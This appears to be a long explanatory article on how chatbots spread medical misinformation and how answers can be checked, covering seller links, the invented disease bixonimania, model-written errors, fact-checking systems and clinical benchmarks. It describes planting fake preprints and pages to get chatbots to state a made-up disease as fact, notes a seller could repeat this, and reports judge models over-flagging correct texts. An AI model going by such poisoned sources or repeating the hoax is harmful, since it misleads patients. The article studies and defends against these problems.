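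The chatbots differed greatly. The last column of the table is an estimate of how often a user would see at least one seller among the sources. It assumes that every answer has nine links, close to the study's average, and that each link is independent of the others:

chance of at least one seller = 1 − (1 − share of links to sellers)⁹

| Chatbot | Links to sellers | Answers with at least one seller (estimate) |
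|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% | 99.9% |
| Gemini | 28% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 92% |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 53% |
| Claude | 4% | 31% |
| Grok | 0.8% | 7% |

Links to sellers probably cluster in certain answers, so the real figures in the last column are likely lower. Still, the range from 0.8% to 53% suggests that developers' choice of search engine or way of selecting pages can affect how often their chatbots send people to clinics.

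Some of the links seem to result from deliberate attempts to rank well in searches. Of the links to sellers in the chatbots' answers, 17.3%, or about 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells. None of the questions mentioned this therapy. The researchers believe that the clinics created the linked pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

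These figures describe the sources the chatbots linked to, so they don't show whether the answers were accurate. A chatbot can link to a clinic and still warn that its treatment is unproven, and an answer without such links can be wrong. The links are still a risk, because a parent who follows one reaches a sales page. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, reports that many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions.

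Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes an earlier audit in *BMJ Open*, for which researchers asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic. Stem cells were among the weakest topics, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026). The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and the chatbots have changed since then, so 49.6% is not a realistic error rate for everyday use today.

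Good sources may also be missing because, according to BMJ Group, chatbots can typically draw only on publicly available scientific articles, which make up 30% to 50% of published studies. A clinic's sales page is free to read, so when the best trials on a topic are behind a paywall, the system may find the full advertisement but only an abstract of the evidence against it.

### The invented disease bixonimania

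A search can also return only false pages. This happened with bixonimania, a made-up illness that Microsoft's Copilot described as real in April 2024. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented it to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts about it and posted two fake studies on a preprint server.

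One of these, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in which blue light turned people's eyelids pink. The team filled it with warnings that a careful reader would notice. It describes the participants as "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The light it calls blue has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Some participants have skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. The supposed authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), do not exist, and the first author's name translates roughly as "lying loser".

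A typical corpus filter would be unlikely to remove this text, because it is fluent, has the usual sections of a medical paper and reports group sizes and significance levels. It also cites nine articles, three of which have "bixonimania" in their titles. Two of those are dated 2023, before the team published anything about the disease, so the field would appear established to a reader or a model.

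Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described symptoms to chatbots, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Other answers came in response to questions that named the disease. Google's Gemini, for example, stated that too much blue light causes it, according to Smithsonian magazine.

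The dates suggest that the earliest of these were adopted errors. Copilot and Gemini described the disease in April 2024, within months of the first blog posts and before the preprint about blue light went online on 6 May. Developers normally finish collecting a corpus many months before they release the model trained on it, so a live search is a much more likely source than training. Answers that chatbots gave in 2025 could have come from either.

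As long as every page matching "bixonimania" comes from its inventors, a question that contains the word almost guarantees this kind of error. The model could detect the jokes in the preprint, but only if the system gives it more than the abstract, which contains few of them.

The invention then reached a journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) is a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, a real condition. Its discussion of screen time calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the invented research. A single sentence in an otherwise ordinary article is very hard for a corpus filter to find.

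The journal published the article on 27 November 2024 and retracted it on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), mentions three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the preprint about blue light on 10 April 2026. The article was online without a warning for 16 months, and the preprint for 23.

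Osmanovic Thunström thinks the journal article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, since many systems favour scientific sources, but the published accounts don't compare answers from before and after the article. They also quote individual answers without giving the number of questions or the share of answers that mentioned the disease. The case shows that a handful of pages can be enough to put an invented disease into a chatbot's answers, but we can't estimate from it how often this happens.

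Search results for bixonimania have since improved because they now include a Wikipedia entry and news stories about the hoax. These don't help with other invented conditions. A seller who wanted to market a cream could make one up in the same way, without the jokes that the hoax included.

### Errors that models write and later models read

So far, people have supplied the false text, but models write a growing share of notes, papers and web pages. Their errors can reach other models in two ways. A later model can retrieve the text while answering a question, or a developer can collect it for the next training corpus, and a model trained on that corpus can learn an error that an earlier model made up.

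The clearest measurement comes from an analysis by Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI, which suggests that at least tens of thousands of scientific publications from 2025 probably contain invalid references generated by AI. Grounded AI sells tools that screen manuscripts for such references, so it benefits if publishers worry about them. Tens of thousands is also a small share of the millions of works published each year, but it indicates that many references invented by models get past authors, reviewers and editors.

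A medical claim with an invalid reference may still be true, and a reader who looks for the source will discover the problem. The danger is greater with a model, which may learn the source's title from the paper and cite it again. Once several papers cite the same nonexistent trial, it looks well established, much as bixonimania did with its three invented articles.

The Nature analysis covers only the step from model to publication. It does not show that a later model learned any of these references. "Vegetative electron microscopy" comes closer to a complete loop, but nobody has shown that a model spread the phrase.

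Some researchers fear that the problem with fake references will soon get out of hand. A simple calculation helps to show when a loop would make errors more common. Suppose model-written pages make up a share *m* of the text about a claim in the next corpus. Let *h* be the share of human-written pages that endorse the false claim, and *r* the share of model-written pages that do. Then

false share in the next corpus = (1 − *m*) × *h* + *m* × *r*

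If the model repeats the claim exactly as often as its corpus does, *r* equals *h* and the share of pages endorsing the claim stays the same. If it always gives the most likely answer, it repeats a myth only when most pages endorse it. Suppose models write 30% of pages (*m* = 30%). Endorsement of a myth found on 30% of human-written pages then falls to 21% of all pages, while endorsement of one found on 60% rises to 72%. Model-written text could therefore weaken myths that most people already reject and strengthen obscure ones, such as the claim about magnets and arthritis.

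Invented errors add to the total in every round. Suppose each model's pages contain the same share of errors as its corpus plus *a* percentage points of new ones. After many rounds, the false share settles at

long-run false share = *h* + *a* × *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

If 1% of human-written text is wrong and new errors add two percentage points, the result is about 1.9% when *m* is 30% and 19% when *m* is 90%. On these assumptions, the loop adds few errors while people write most of the text on a subject, but many once they write hardly any of it.

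The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result. Developers filter each new corpus, and people correct some errors. Many invented errors are also scattered, so later models may not repeat them. But people copy from chatbots, which can raise *h* as well. Problems are most likely with rare diseases, because a few model-written pages could outnumber all the pages people have written about them.

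An error in a patient's record can spread from one model to the next without any retraining. Suppose a model summarises the discharge note about cold milk for the family doctor, and the summary goes into the record. A few weeks later, another model prepares a referral letter from that record and finds the advice in two documents, which seem to confirm each other although one is a copy. If the letter repeats the advice, the next model will find it in three. Omar and colleagues tested only a single model reading a single note, so we can't use their acceptance rates to determine how far an error would travel. If each of three models independently passed it on half the time, it would reach the end of the chain in one case in eight. But each extra copy may make the next model more likely to accept the error, so the real figure could be much higher.

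## Checking an answer before it reaches a patient or clinician

A system that checks the finished answer can catch a false claim whether it came from the training corpus, a fine-tuning set, a discharge note or a web page. An answer is also much shorter than a corpus, so a developer can check each claim far more thoroughly. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* covers 55 studies from 2020 to 2024. Their methods range from small classifiers that label tweets as true or false to systems that compare claims with PubMed, an index of medical research. Twenty-seven of the studies dealt with public misinformation, 13 with errors in clinical text and only 15 with hallucination.

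Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether her eight-year-old daughter, who weighs 25 kg and has the flu, can take aspirin. The chatbot drafts an answer saying that aspirin is safe and giving a dose. This is dangerous because aspirin given to children with viral infections can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness of the liver and brain. A checking system would split the draft into claims, look for evidence on each one, judge whether the evidence supports it, and decide what to do with the draft.

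| Claim in the draft | What the approved sources contain | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza is a viral infection | The same statement | Supported | Show |
| Antibiotics do not cure influenza | The same statement | Supported | Show |
| Aspirin lowers fever | The same statement | Supported | Show, with the warning below |
| Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections | A warning about Reye's syndrome | Contradicted | Correct |
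| The girl can take 300 mg every four hours | Advice not to give her aspirin | Contradicted | Withhold |
| A cool bedroom shortens the illness by a day | Nothing | Not addressed | Leave out |

If the mother had added that her daughter had already taken aspirin and was now vomiting and confused, the system should tell her to seek emergency care as well as correcting the answer. A system run by a hospital should also alert a clinician.

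### Splitting an answer into claims

Half of the claims in the draft answer are true, so a single score for the whole answer could hide the dangerous claim. Most systems therefore have a language model rewrite the answer as short statements that make sense on their own. For example, the false claim "It is safe for children" has to become "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections" so that it names the drug and the illness to look up.

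Models are fairly good at splitting an answer into statements that can be checked. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a doctor checked 330 statements that GPT-4 had extracted from 72 answers. All of them were in the original answers, but GPT-4 had left out six others, which a checker working from its list would never have seen.

Splitting a text into separate claims can also create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital summary that listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had found no evidence of. The model turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had found no infection around the eyes, which such a scan can't detect.

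Some errors appear only when claims are combined. An answer may correctly state that tetracycline treats Lyme disease and that the patient is 28 weeks pregnant, but still be wrong to recommend tetracycline for her. When the answer is split into claims for checking, each claim therefore has to include the relevant patient details, for example "Tetracycline is suitable for a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant". Even then, checking claims one by one can't reveal that a necessary warning is missing.

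### Retrieval from approved sources

The next step is to find evidence. If the developer limits the search to guidelines and other vetted texts, the system can't retrieve a clinic's sales page or a hoax.

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a complete system of this kind. They cut cancer guidelines into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. GPT-4o answered a question using the seven passages closest to it in meaning, then split the answer into claims, usually about seven. For each claim, the system again retrieved seven passages, and GPT-4o labelled the claim true or false. It rewrote the false claims, checked them again for up to three rounds and put the corrections into the answer. The question also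 counted as evidence, so the system didn't reject a claim about a patient's age just because no guideline mentions it.

Medical experts then judged the results on four sets of questions.

| Questions | False claims caught (recall) | Flagged claims that were false (precision) | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
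| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 real cases from a hospital's tumour board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system often caught wrong drug doses and did more good than harm on every set. But on questions not used for tuning, it missed about half of the false claims. These estimates are imprecise because false claims were rare. In the second set, hallucinations and inaccuracies made up about 3% of the 404 claims, or roughly a dozen. The study's abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, but that result comes from one model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions.

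When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, recall rose from 44% to 78% but precision fell from 95% to 61%, so the system missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. They accepted the extra false alarms because they expected the rewriting step to leave wrongly flagged claims intact. It usually did, but in the tumour board cases it turned 17% of them into false claims.

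The team also compared the system with a simpler method, having a model criticise and revise its own answer. On a test of how well answers follow guidelines, GPT-4o's score rose by 2.9 points with self-criticism and 1.1 with fact-checking. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, gained 0.8 points with self-criticism and 4.4 with fact-checking. A large model may already have much of the knowledge it needs to correct its answer, whereas a small one has to get it from the references. But the test awards points for covering what physicians expect to see, so self-criticism may have raised GPT-4o's score by adding details rather than removing errors.

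Retrieval fails when the closest passage isn't the relevant one. A passage about fever in adults closely matches a claim about aspirin and fever but may not mention Reye's syndrome. Splitting a guideline into passages can also separate a recommendation from its exceptions, which is one reason to let the passages overlap.

### Citation checks

According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, when an answer includes references, a checker can ask whether each source exists, supports the specific claim, and is adequate for the reader and the decision being made.

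Software can check whether a cited source exists by looking up its web address or title. In the 2024 test by Wu and colleagues, only 40% to 70% of the addresses from models without web access led to a working page. For research papers, the checker should search a database of publications and not rely on other papers' reference lists, which may themselves contain fabricated references. A *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). About one paper in 900 was affected, and the rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

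Wu's team built SourceCheckup to test whether an answer's sources support its claims. It splits the answer into statements, downloads every source and has GPT-4 compare each statement with each source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it. On 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

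The larger version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Answers in the earlier test contained about five statements each. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of answers of that length would be fully supported. The actual figure is just over half, so unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers.

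A statement that no cited source supports may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training. Sources can also support false statements. A bracelet shop's article fully supports the claim that magnets relieve arthritis, and a retracted paper supports its own conclusion. A citation check therefore does little against inherited errors unless it also examines the source's quality, including its date, type and whether a journal has retracted it.

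### Comparison with the patient's record

VeriFact compares each claim in a summary with the patient's record, because guidelines can't show whether the summary is right about that patient. It retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from earlier notes, and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, classifies the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by them. In one case, a model-written summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact flagged this because the nurses' notes gave a procedure as the reason.

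Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement. On model-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final verdict on up to 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims.

These figures are a poor measure of how many errors VeriFact catches, because most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, so labelling everything "supported" would also have produced high agreement. The clinicians also found the errors hard to judge. Their agreement with one another fell to 34% on claims in model-written summaries that at least one of them had labelled "not supported".

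VeriFact also treats the record as true. If a discharge note recommends cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus, a summary that repeats the advice will pass the check. A hospital would also need to check treatment advice against guidelines.

### Knowledge graphs

A medical knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between pairs of items, such as a drug and a disease it treats or a side effect it causes. A checker puts a claim from the model's answer into the same form and looks for a matching or conflicting link.

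This can catch errors that a text search misses. In an example from Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, the retrieved passages don't mention Reye's syndrome, and the text checker gives the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections a 93% probability of being supported. The graph gives it only 5%. The system combines the two using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)):

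combined log-odds = β × log-odds from the text + (1 − β) × log-odds from the graph

The result in the example is 18%, so the system rejects the claim. This result implies a weight β of about 0.26 for the text. The system uses the graph only when the text score is above 70% and the graph score is below 30%. The graph can therefore make the system reject a claim that seemed well supported, but it can't make the system accept a true claim that the text checker rejected.

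The main weakness is missing links in the graph. Ji and colleagues compared a graph that covered 62.7% of the pairs in their claims with one that covered 94.2%. Adding the smaller graph raised the share of claims labelled as contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%, while adding the larger one lowered it to 25.2%. The smaller graph lacked a link between ibuprofen and stomach problems, for example, so the system rejected a correct claim about this side effect. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, but the two graphs also contain different kinds of links. The shares of contradicted claims are also based on the checker's own labels, not on confirmed errors.

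The graph was most useful for drugs. When it changed a verdict, the change was correct for 72% of claims about side effects and 68% of claims about treatments. For general lifestyle advice, it made 23% of the changed verdicts worse. Ji and colleagues also report that, on claims where the verdicts with and without the graph differed, people agreed with 69.8% of the verdicts made with it and 63.4% of those made without it. These figures are hard to interpret because only one of two opposite verdicts can match the human label, so the percentages shouldn't add up to more than 100.

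A link between two items also leaves out conditions. "Aspirin treats fever" is a correct link, but it contains no age limit.

### Fixed rules for doses and interactions

A fixed rule can include such limits. One rule might block any answer that recommends aspirin to someone under 16, and another might compare the dose with a maximum:

daily dose per kilogram = single dose × doses per day ÷ body weight

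The girl in the example weighs 25 kg, so 300 mg six times a day is 1,800 mg, or 72 mg per kilogram per day. If the limit were 60 mg per kilogram per day, a number invented for this example, the dose rule would flag this even without the age rule. An interaction rule similarly compares each recommended drug with a list of the patient's other medicines.

Rules give the same result every time and don't depend on what a model learned from the web, so they are a good defence against errors that the answering model and a checking model share. Ji and colleagues' results on side effects and treatments give a rough idea of what stored drug facts can add, although their graph produces scores rather than fixed limits.

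Calculating a dose is easier than getting the information it requires. A model first has to extract the drug, strength, unit and frequency from ordinary language, and a phrase like "one tablet when needed" doesn't contain enough information. If a mother asking about her daughter's dose doesn't mention the girl's weight or other medicines, the system should ask about them before it gives a dose.

Rules also cover only the problems their writers anticipated. A table of medicines probably wouldn't have helped the man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide, because he wasn't asking about a medicine. A rule that adjusts doses for kidney function can itself contain an error if it still uses a race-based equation. Some exceptions to a rule are legitimate. Specialists give aspirin to children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, so a hospital's system should send such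 a case to a clinician instead of blocking it.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Another method needs no references. The system asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same fact count as one. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

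semantic entropy = sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. For ten answers, it is 0 if they all have the same meaning, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they have ten different meanings. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a similar but wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning.

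Comparing several answers to the same question works for invented errors because they tend to vary. Suppose a model doesn't know a dose and picks one of ten wrong doses at random. The chance that five answers all give the same wrong dose is 10 × 0.1⁵, or 0.01%. But if the model has learned a myth and repeats it 95% of the time, the chance that all five answers repeat it is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The check would then usually treat the myth as reliable. It would do better with a myth that the model repeats only 30% of the time, because the answers would contradict one another.

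Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't help with consistent errors learned from bad training data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by asking four models science and trivia questions. They called an error consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning. When errors varied, semantic entropy rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 82% to 92% of the time. For consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, often worse than guessing, because right answers sometimes vary a little and these errors by definition never did.

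Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. This check may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may cause consistent errors, but they didn't test this. Repeated mistakes in reasoning could also cause them.

A different model can help catch errors that one model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Adding information from a second model's internal activity to a trained error detector improved its recognition of consistent errors in all eight main comparisons. Models might share popular medical myths more often than they share errors on trivia questions, because developers train them on much of the same web text.

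### A second model as judge

Nearly all of these systems use a language model to decide whether evidence supports a claim. A developer can also ask a model to judge a claim without giving it evidence. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in health care, describes a study in which o3-mini rated summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Its ratings agreed closely with the physicians' (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But the ratings also covered qualities such as organisation, so this agreement doesn't show how many false claims the model would catch.

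*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly with 2,116 Chinese medical texts from encyclopedias, question-and-answer pages and forums. Half were correct, and half contained a single error, such as listing intermittent cardiac arrest among the symptoms of varicose veins. Twenty models had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, where it was.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

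F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model had an F1 score of 0.71 at recognising texts with errors, compared with an average of 0.75 for three medical professionals. The model's score is only slightly above the 0.67 that a checker would get by flagging every text, with 100% recall and 50% precision. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 0.67.

Because half of the texts were correct, the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the published figures as recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1 and the medical model XiaoYi. "Debate" means that several copies of the model discussed each text before reaching a verdict.

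| Checker | Errors caught | Correct texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with debate | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieved texts | 87% | 49% |
| XiaoYi | 76% | 38% |
| XiaoYi with debate | 82% | 53% |
| XiaoYi with retrieved texts | 78% | 31% |

He and colleagues call this tendency "over-criticism". They suspect that debate makes it worse because proposing a new error is a more visible contribution than agreeing that a text is correct. Making a model reason for longer didn't help either.

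Retrieved texts reduced the false alarms, but their source affected the results. For the results in the table, the texts came from the same collection as the test material and may have included correct versions of some test texts, which would make the task easier. When He and colleagues used journals and guidelines instead, DeepSeek-R1 located 71% of the errors, down from 76% without any references, although its precision improved. They attribute the drop to passages that were authoritative but not relevant to the claim.

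The models detected fabricated misinformation more reliably than mistakes in encyclopedia articles, where often only one detail is wrong in otherwise sound text. When a text did contain an error, they also sometimes flagged a correct sentence instead. A system that rewrites flagged sentences would then damage the correct one and leave the error in place.

MedFact's texts are harder to classify than those in ordinary use, because the team removed any that seven leading models had all classified correctly. Current models would also do better than those of 2025. The false alarms still show that recall alone is not enough to judge a checker.

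### When the checker has learned the same myths

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot writes 1,000 answers and 200 of them are wrong. A checker with 90% recall catches 180 of them and misses 20. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also withholds 40 of the 800 correct answers. Users see 780 answers, of which 20, or 2.6%, are wrong, compared with 20% without the checker.

Now suppose that the checker learned many of the same myths as the chatbot, and its recall falls to 50%. It misses 100 wrong answers, so users see 860 answers and 11.6% of them are wrong. In general, if *w* is the share of answers that are wrong,

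share of shown answers that are wrong = *w* × (1 − recall) ÷ [*w* × (1 − recall) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

Recall could fall to 50% if half of the errors were inherited and the checker caught 90% of the other errors but only 10% of the inherited ones.

The developer might not notice the false answers that the checker misses. If a third model that has learned the same myths grades the test, it will mark many of those answers as correct, and the measured recall will stay high. Ji and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They trained their checkers to imitate GPT-4.1 and then evaluated them against GPT-4.1's labels, although people also checked some of the results.

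Adding another checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent checkers with 90% recall would together miss only 1% of the wrong answers, or two out of 200, but would withhold about 78 good ones. If both had learned the same myths, most of the wrong answers missed by one would also get past the other. The same applies to a jury of models that vote on each claim, a method that *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* recommends for monitoring clinical summaries. A developer who wants protection against inherited errors should combine a model with a check that isn't derived from the same web text, such as dose rules or current guidelines, and test the system on known myths that experts have labelled.

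### Delay, withheld answers and gaps in the references

The time and money needed to check an answer depend mainly on the size of the checking model. Ji and colleagues' small checkers took about 0.3 seconds and cost $0.0004 per claim, while GPT-4.1 took 2.1 seconds and cost $0.02. Checking seven claims one after another would therefore take about 2 seconds and cost about 0.3 cents with a small checker, compared with 15 seconds and 14 cents with GPT-4.1. Vladika and colleagues' full system, which also rewrites claims, used around ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone. The wait may be more acceptable to a clinician who wants a treatment plan than to a patient in a chat.

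Blocking a good answer can also do harm. If the chatbot correctly tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance and the checker blocks the answer, he may wait. Urgent advice to seek care should appear at once, even if the rest of the answer is still being checked. Sending every flagged answer to a clinician avoids losing good answers but takes a lot of clinicians' time. In the first version of the invented example, the checker flags 220 of the 1,000 answers, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 37 hours.

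The references used to check answers can be wrong or out of date. A system that automatically corrected claims using the 2015 hepatitis B guideline would replace the new treatment threshold with the old one. Such errors are easier to fix when guidelines are kept outside the model. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* points out that a hospital can then apply an update immediately, without retraining the model. Someone still has to notice the new edition, remove the old one and check that the dose rules and knowledge graph match the new one.

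The references don't address many claims. Vladika and colleagues' system has only two verdicts, true and false, so GPT-4o must choose one even when no passage is relevant. VeriFact has a third verdict, "not addressed", which is safer because it distinguishes missing evidence from contradiction. However, VeriFact often labelled claims "not supported" when clinicians considered them "not addressed".

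How the system should handle such a claim depends on the harm it could cause. The advice about a cool bedroom is harmless, and the system can leave it out or mark it as unconfirmed. A claim that would change someone's treatment, such as the advice about cold milk, should not reach a patient just because no guideline rejects it. For an invented disease such as bixonimania, the system should answer that it found no reliable source describing the condition. The same policy would withhold some true statements about rare diseases, which often have no guidelines, so patients with these diseases would lose the most useful information.

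## Testing and supervising models in clinical use

Automated checks miss some errors, so a hospital also has to test the whole system before using it and supervise it afterwards. Developers often cite a model's score on medical exam questions. A high score is poor evidence that the model avoids repeating myths, although it is good evidence of medical knowledge.

### Why exam scores miss inherited errors

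Exam questions differ greatly from what patients ask. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. The exam question describes a 46-year-old woman's double vision, weight loss, pulse and thyroid gland, and offers several explanations, one of them correct. A typical patient's question, "How do I get rid of my headache?", leaves out age, medicines and other symptoms.

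Medical exams test what doctors have learned, so they rarely ask about popular myths. Suppose an exam of 1,000 questions contained five on claims like the one about magnets. A model that got all five wrong would lose half a percentage point. Exam questions also seldom assume something false, as patients' questions often do, and they always include the right answer among the options.

The marking also doesn't penalize omissions. A model that picks the right antibiotic gets full marks even if it would never have warned the patient about a dangerous interaction. Exam scores can fail to reveal even deliberate damage. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to discourage vaccination, its exam score barely changed.

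### What a targeted test needs

A test for inherited errors starts with a list of disputed claims, each with a verdict that clinicians have checked against current evidence. The list should include obscure claims as well as famous ones, because developers have probably already trained their models to reject the famous ones. It also needs true statements that sound doubtful, so that a model can't pass by rejecting everything.

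Each claim then needs several phrasings, since a model may reject a myth in one and repeat it in another.

| Phrasing | Example | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | Do magnetic bracelets relieve arthritis? | The model endorses the myth |
| Loaded question | How many hours a day should I wear my bracelet for arthritis? | It accepts the premise |
| Personal account | My bracelet has helped, so can I stop my methotrexate? | It misses the danger of stopping an effective drug |
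| Writing task | Write a product description for an arthritis bracelet | It repeats a claim that it rejects elsewhere |
| Clinical note | Summarise this note, which recommends a bracelet instead of methotrexate | It copies the advice without a warning |

Testing for outdated guidance requires cases in which the old and new advice differ, such as the man with hepatitis B who qualifies for treatment only under the 2024 guideline. Someone has to review these cases whenever a guideline changes, or the test will count outdated answers as correct.

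Errors also need severity ratings. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. A model that makes 20 mild errors therefore scores 20, while one that makes two severe errors scores 48 and rates worse despite making fewer errors. Testers should also list severe errors separately, because a good average score can hide an error that could kill a patient.

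A few correct answers prove little. If a model gives *n* independent answers to a type of question and none is wrong, its true error rate could still be as high as

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

with 95% confidence. Thirty correct answers are therefore compatible with an error rate of about 10%, and it takes 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

The hospital should repeat the test after every update, including changes to the instructions or the retrieved sources, and compare the results question by question. Suppose the old version got 40 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 38 wrong. The total has hardly changed, but if the old version made only 18 of those 38 errors, the update has introduced 20 new ones.

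Part of the test should stay private so that developers can't train on it. The NOHARM team demonstrated the risk by training a small medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on the published 30% of their cases. It then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. The team also found that clinical products scored lower when people typed in the cases than when software sent them directly. The two rounds took place at different times, so product updates may explain part of the gap, but a hospital should still test the product its staff will use.

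### Severe errors in NOHARM

NOHARM is a benchmark of medical advice built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. It has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and ten variants of each case that differ in details that should not affect the advice. The researchers altered the cases so that nobody could identify the patients.

Each case has a list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, with 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. A rating from 4 to 6 means it is uncertain whether the doctor should take the action.

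Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error, based on the World Health Organization's definition of severe harm. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed, and otherwise as moderate.

The latest version covers 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that search medical literature. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that among the general models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick the highest, at 24.5%. Doing nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

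The ranking at the top is uncertain. AMBOSS, in *Independent benchmark* (2026), and Doximity, in a blog post, each advertise first place for their own tool, but the researchers found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools. With only 100 separate cases, a rate of 9% has a confidence interval of roughly 5% to 16%.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an urgent test. In these cases the model may have learned from incomplete text, overlooked a detail or given a short answer, but it has usually not repeated a false claim. General models did better when the prompt asked for a complete plan, which suggests they already had some of the missing knowledge.

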